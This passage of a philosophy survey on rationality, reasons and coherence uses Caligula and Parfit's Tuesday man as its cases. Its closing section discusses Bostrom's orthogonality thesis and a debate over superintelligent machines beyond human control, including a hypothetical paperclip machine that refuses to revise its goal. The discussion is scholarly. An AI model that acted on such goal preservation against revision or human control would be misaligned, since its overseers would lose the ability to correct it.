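Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord hold that being rational consists in responding correctly to the reasons available to you. According to a review of his book *The Normativity of Rationality*, Kiesewetter complains that it is unclear what it means for rationality to require something we may have no reason to do. If he and Lord are right, nobody has to ask why she should be rational, because rationality requires only what her available reasons require. Schmidt, in *Should we respond correctly to our reasons?*, adds that these must be genuine normative reasons.

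Kiesewetter and Lord explain incoherence by claiming that whenever someone's attitudes are incoherent, her available reasons fail to support at least one of them. For example, her evidence cannot adequately support both a belief and its denial. Worsnip offers an apparent counterexample. Mabel searches a house after a murder, and the clues she finds don't point to anyone. Her great-aunt Miss Marple, who is famously good at assessing evidence, mistakenly tells her that they point to the vicar. Mabel's evidence now seems to support suspending judgement about the vicar while believing that her evidence incriminates him. *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* replies that evidence cannot be misleading about itself, and so never supports incoherent beliefs.

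Fogal and Worsnip argue that the two-kinds view survives even if Kiesewetter and Lord's claim is true. Tom's belief that he can't fly is well supported, so a theory on which only unsupported attitudes are mistakes can't count that belief as part of a further mistake. The claim also wouldn't show that Caligula responds correctly to his reasons, because it implies that everyone who does so is coherent, not that everyone who is coherent does so.

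Lord's version of the theory has a surprising consequence for Caligula. In Lord's example, a waiter tells Lois that her fish contains salmonella, but she eats it because a renowned food scientist has assured her that salmonella is harmless. She knows the fact that is a reason not to eat, but she doesn't seem irrational. Lord concludes that possessing a reason takes more than knowing the fact. It also requires knowing how to use the reason, which involves being disposed to act on it.

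Fogal and Worsnip object that rationality would then never require anyone to do something he has no disposition to do. A flat-earther would escape criticism precisely because the evidence did not move him at all. So would Caligula, who has no hidden sympathy and so is not disposed to stop when his victims scream. Yet a milder tyrant who felt a pang of pity and carried on could be irrational. Lord suggested in reply that someone with no such disposition at all would have to be very odd. This may save Lord's verdict on most flat-earthers, but it doesn't help with Caligula, because the example is designed to make him very odd.

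Fogal and Worsnip have a simpler explanation of why Lois is not irrational. Her reason not to eat the fish depends on several facts together, including that it contains salmonella and that salmonella is harmful, and she has no way of knowing that salmonella is harmful. They contrast her with Lewis, who has fallen ill from spoiled food before and knows what scientists say about bacteria, but thinks all bacteria are harmless because they are "natural". He is irrational to eat the fish. Caligula is closer to Lewis than to Lois, since Caligula knows all the facts about what he does to people.

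### Safaei's case for something more than reasons

Safaei (2024), in *Rationality and Responding to Normative Reasons*, argues that rationality cannot consist only in responding to reasons. His example is Jane, whose emotions always lead her to do what she morally ought to do, although she doesn't know how reliable they are. A philosophy professor convinces her, with sophisticated arguments, that nobody may ever break a promise. Jane then meets someone in urgent need whom she can help only by breaking a promise. She concludes that she ought to keep the promise, but her emotions lead her to help anyway, and she criticises herself for being weak.

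Safaei thinks that Jane's act is a correct response to her reasons, since it comes from a reliable competence to respond to them. Her belief that she ought to keep the promise is also a correct response to the evidence she possesses, because she cannot find the flaw in the professor's arguments. Kiesewetter and Lord would therefore have no grounds to criticise her, even though she acts against her own judgement, which seems irrational.

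The most doubtful claim is that Jane's belief is rational. Safaei argues that nobody can fairly blame her for it, and that blameless irrationality is impossible. But someone who reasons absurdly because a colleague has secretly drugged his coffee seems both blameless and irrational. Safaei could instead argue that Jane's belief is rational because she has heard strong arguments she can't answer. His opponents can reply that her evidence still counts against the professor's conclusion. Nomy Arpaly says the same of the mistaken beliefs in similar cases, such as Huck's.

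If Safaei is right, Jane does what her reasons support but is incoherent, which makes her the opposite of Caligula. Her case is a reason to keep coherence as part of rationality, but it does not show that coherence is enough for rationality.

### The verdicts

Suppose for now that suffering gives everyone a reason not to cause it and gives each person a reason to avoid it in his own future. The table shows what each view then seems to imply about Caligula and the man who ignores future Tuesdays. These verdicts are inferences from what the philosophers hold about other cases.

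| View | Caligula | The Tuesday man |
|---|---|---|
| Fogal and Worsnip | Coherent but unreasonable | Coherent on Monday but unreasonable |
| Kolodny | Rational if he does what he thinks he has reason to do, but this is no point in favour of torture | Rational on the same condition, but this is no point in favour of choosing agony |
| Kiesewetter | Irrational | Irrational |
| Lord | Not irrational, because he has no disposition to stop | Unclear, because he does act on the prospect of pain on other days |
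| Safaei | Free of Jane's fault, with no further verdict | Free of Jane's fault if he sees no reason to avoid the agony, with no further verdict |

The Tuesday man is a hard case for Lord because he knows how to use the fact that an operation will be agonising, and does so whenever the operation falls on a Wednesday. If this general ability is enough to possess a reason, he possesses one that he ignores. If he also needs to be disposed to avoid agony that he knows will fall on a Tuesday, he does not possess the reason, and his indifference excuses him just as Caligula's does.

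### What is left to dispute

If an agent's reasons instead follow from his own values, as Street holds, then Caligula responds to every practical reason he has, and he is substantively as well as structurally rational. A Humean can therefore accept the two-kinds view, on which coherence and response to reasons are different, and claim that Caligula has both.

She can also accept that coherent beliefs may be irrational. *The Unity of Evidence and Coherence* mentions Magic Feldman, an imaginary person who has the beliefs of the basketball player Magic Johnson and the experiences of the philosopher Richard Feldman. His beliefs fit together, but they don't fit what he sees and hears. Caligula's beliefs do fit his evidence, including the evidence that his victims are in agony. To show that Caligula is also coherent but irrational, an objectivist needs something that can count against an end as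 experience counts against a belief, whatever the agent already values, and Humeans deny that any such thing exists.

The distinction also lets a subjectivist treat the two agents differently. If Sobel is right that a person's later reasons already count now, the Tuesday man is coherent but unreasonable on Monday, whereas Caligula need not be unreasonable.

Risberg and Fogal (2025) argue in *Coherence and Incoherence* that attitudes can avoid incoherence without being coherent, as a random collection of unrelated attitudes can. They defend an account of coherence that focuses on support. By that standard, the Tuesday man might be less coherent than Caligula, because his concern for the rest of his life does not support his indifference to Tuesdays, whereas Caligula's plans and pleasures all support a single aim.

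Objectivists might also disagree about whether "irrational" is the right word for Caligula. Safaei notes that Lord connects irrationality with the criticism people express with words such as "senseless", "stupid" and "crazy". Many people would use these words for the Tuesday man, but would call Caligula evil. Parfit, too, was willing to call lack of concern for others deplorable without calling it irrational. An objectivist could therefore say that Caligula ignores decisive reasons without calling him irrational, and a Humean would disagree with her just as much.

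### What it would settle if Caligula had a reason to stop

Suppose objectivists win this argument and Caligula comes to know that he ought to stop. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that such knowledge does not settle what to do. Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* argues that people often know truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes. Clarke-Doane agrees that there are such truths, but thinks they cannot settle practical questions in the way many realists want.

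Street had imagined communities whose evaluative words pick out different properties. To apply this to Caligula, suppose that his court has a word, "ought-twin", that picks out whatever causes the most suffering. We say truly that he ought to stop, and his courtiers say truly that he ought-twin to continue. Williamson points out that both groups may be stating truths that don't depend on their attitudes. Clarke-Doane accepts this, but replies that the two groups still disagree about what to do. A Caligula who knew both truths would have to choose which to act on. Telling him that he ought to do what he ought to do wouldn't settle the choice, because his courtiers could likewise tell him that he ought-twin to do what he ought-twin to do.

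One response is that our word marks a deeper division in nature than theirs does. Clarke-Doane answers with an example from Matti Eklund. Suppose two communities use "tasty" for different foods, and one community's word happens to match the presence of a certain chemical element. This would not show that its members had better taste. Another response is that there is no such property as what one ought-twin to do. Clarke-Doane replies that Caligula could still ask whether to be guided by what he ought to do, since he can ask what to do about any fact.

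A more promising response is that knowing what one ought to do settles what to do. Clarke-Doane asks what "settles" means. If it describes a factual relation, the courtiers can describe a rival relation, "settling-twin", and the question of what to do is open again. If it expresses a commitment, the commitment, not the knowledge, ends the deliberation.

Enkrasia, the requirement to intend what one believes one ought to do, seems to supply the missing connection, because Caligula would become incoherent if he believed that he ought to stop and carried on. Clarke-Doane would answer that rationality has a twin too, which requires Caligula to intend whatever he knows he ought-twin to do. But one could make the same move about belief by defining "evidence-twin" so that dark clouds support expecting sunshine, and hardly anyone would conclude that knowing what the evidence supports leaves open whether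 to expect rain. Clarke-Doane intends his argument to cover beliefs as well as acts, so this does not refute him, but it makes his conclusion harder to accept.

In any case, the argument does not favour the Humean, because it applies to every theory on which claims about reasons state facts. Street makes such a claim when she says that Caligula's values give him conclusive reason to torture. Caligula could know that this was true and still wonder whether to act on his values. A view like Gibbard's, on which calling an act rational does not report a fact, avoids the problem.

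Clarke-Doane also suggests that people may not need to know what they ought to do. To decide whether to help a drowning child, we need to know that he is drowning and that we can help, but perhaps not that helping would be good. Similarly, a senator can decide to free Caligula's prisoners without knowing whether Caligula has a reason to release them. Whether he has one would matter more if she tried to persuade him to stop, because it would affect what she could truthfully tell him.

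### Intelligence and final goals

For some purposes, one can leave open whether these agents are irrational, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), a paper about artificial minds. He defends his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of his examples, a machine whose only fundamental goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, closely resembles the grass counter.

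Bostrom quotes Parfit's description of the Tuesday man as a possible objection. He answers that he need not decide whether the man is irrational, so long as the man is not necessarily unintelligent. Someone could be excellent at planning and still lack the sensitivity to objective reasons that full rationality may require. Bostrom concentrates on planning because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and they could greatly affect the world whether or not they count as rational.

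Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to an argument that superintelligent machines threaten human existence. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with a second premise, that such machines are a realistic prospect and would be beyond human control. Müller and Cannon think the second premise concerns general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a machine with more general intelligence should be able to do so too. If "intelligence" means only skill in pursuing given goals in the orthogonality thesis but something broader in the second premise, the conclusion does not follow.

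Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that skill in pursuing goals is enough for both premises. A machine that wants only to make paperclips could consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. But it would need a criterion for comparing the goals, and its criterion is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it would keep its goal. It might change if a stronger machine threatened to destroy every paperclip unless it did, but it would do so for the sake of paperclips.

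This shows why such a machine would rarely find it useful to change its goal. Müller and Cannon are more interested in whether it might see that the goal is not worth having. Häggström admits that his reasoning would mostly fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and knowing them compelled such an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. An objectivist about Caligula holds that his victims' suffering gives him a reason to stop even if no amount of thought would move him. She therefore does not need the whole combination, and can accept Bostrom's thesis while still saying that Caligula is ignoring a reason.
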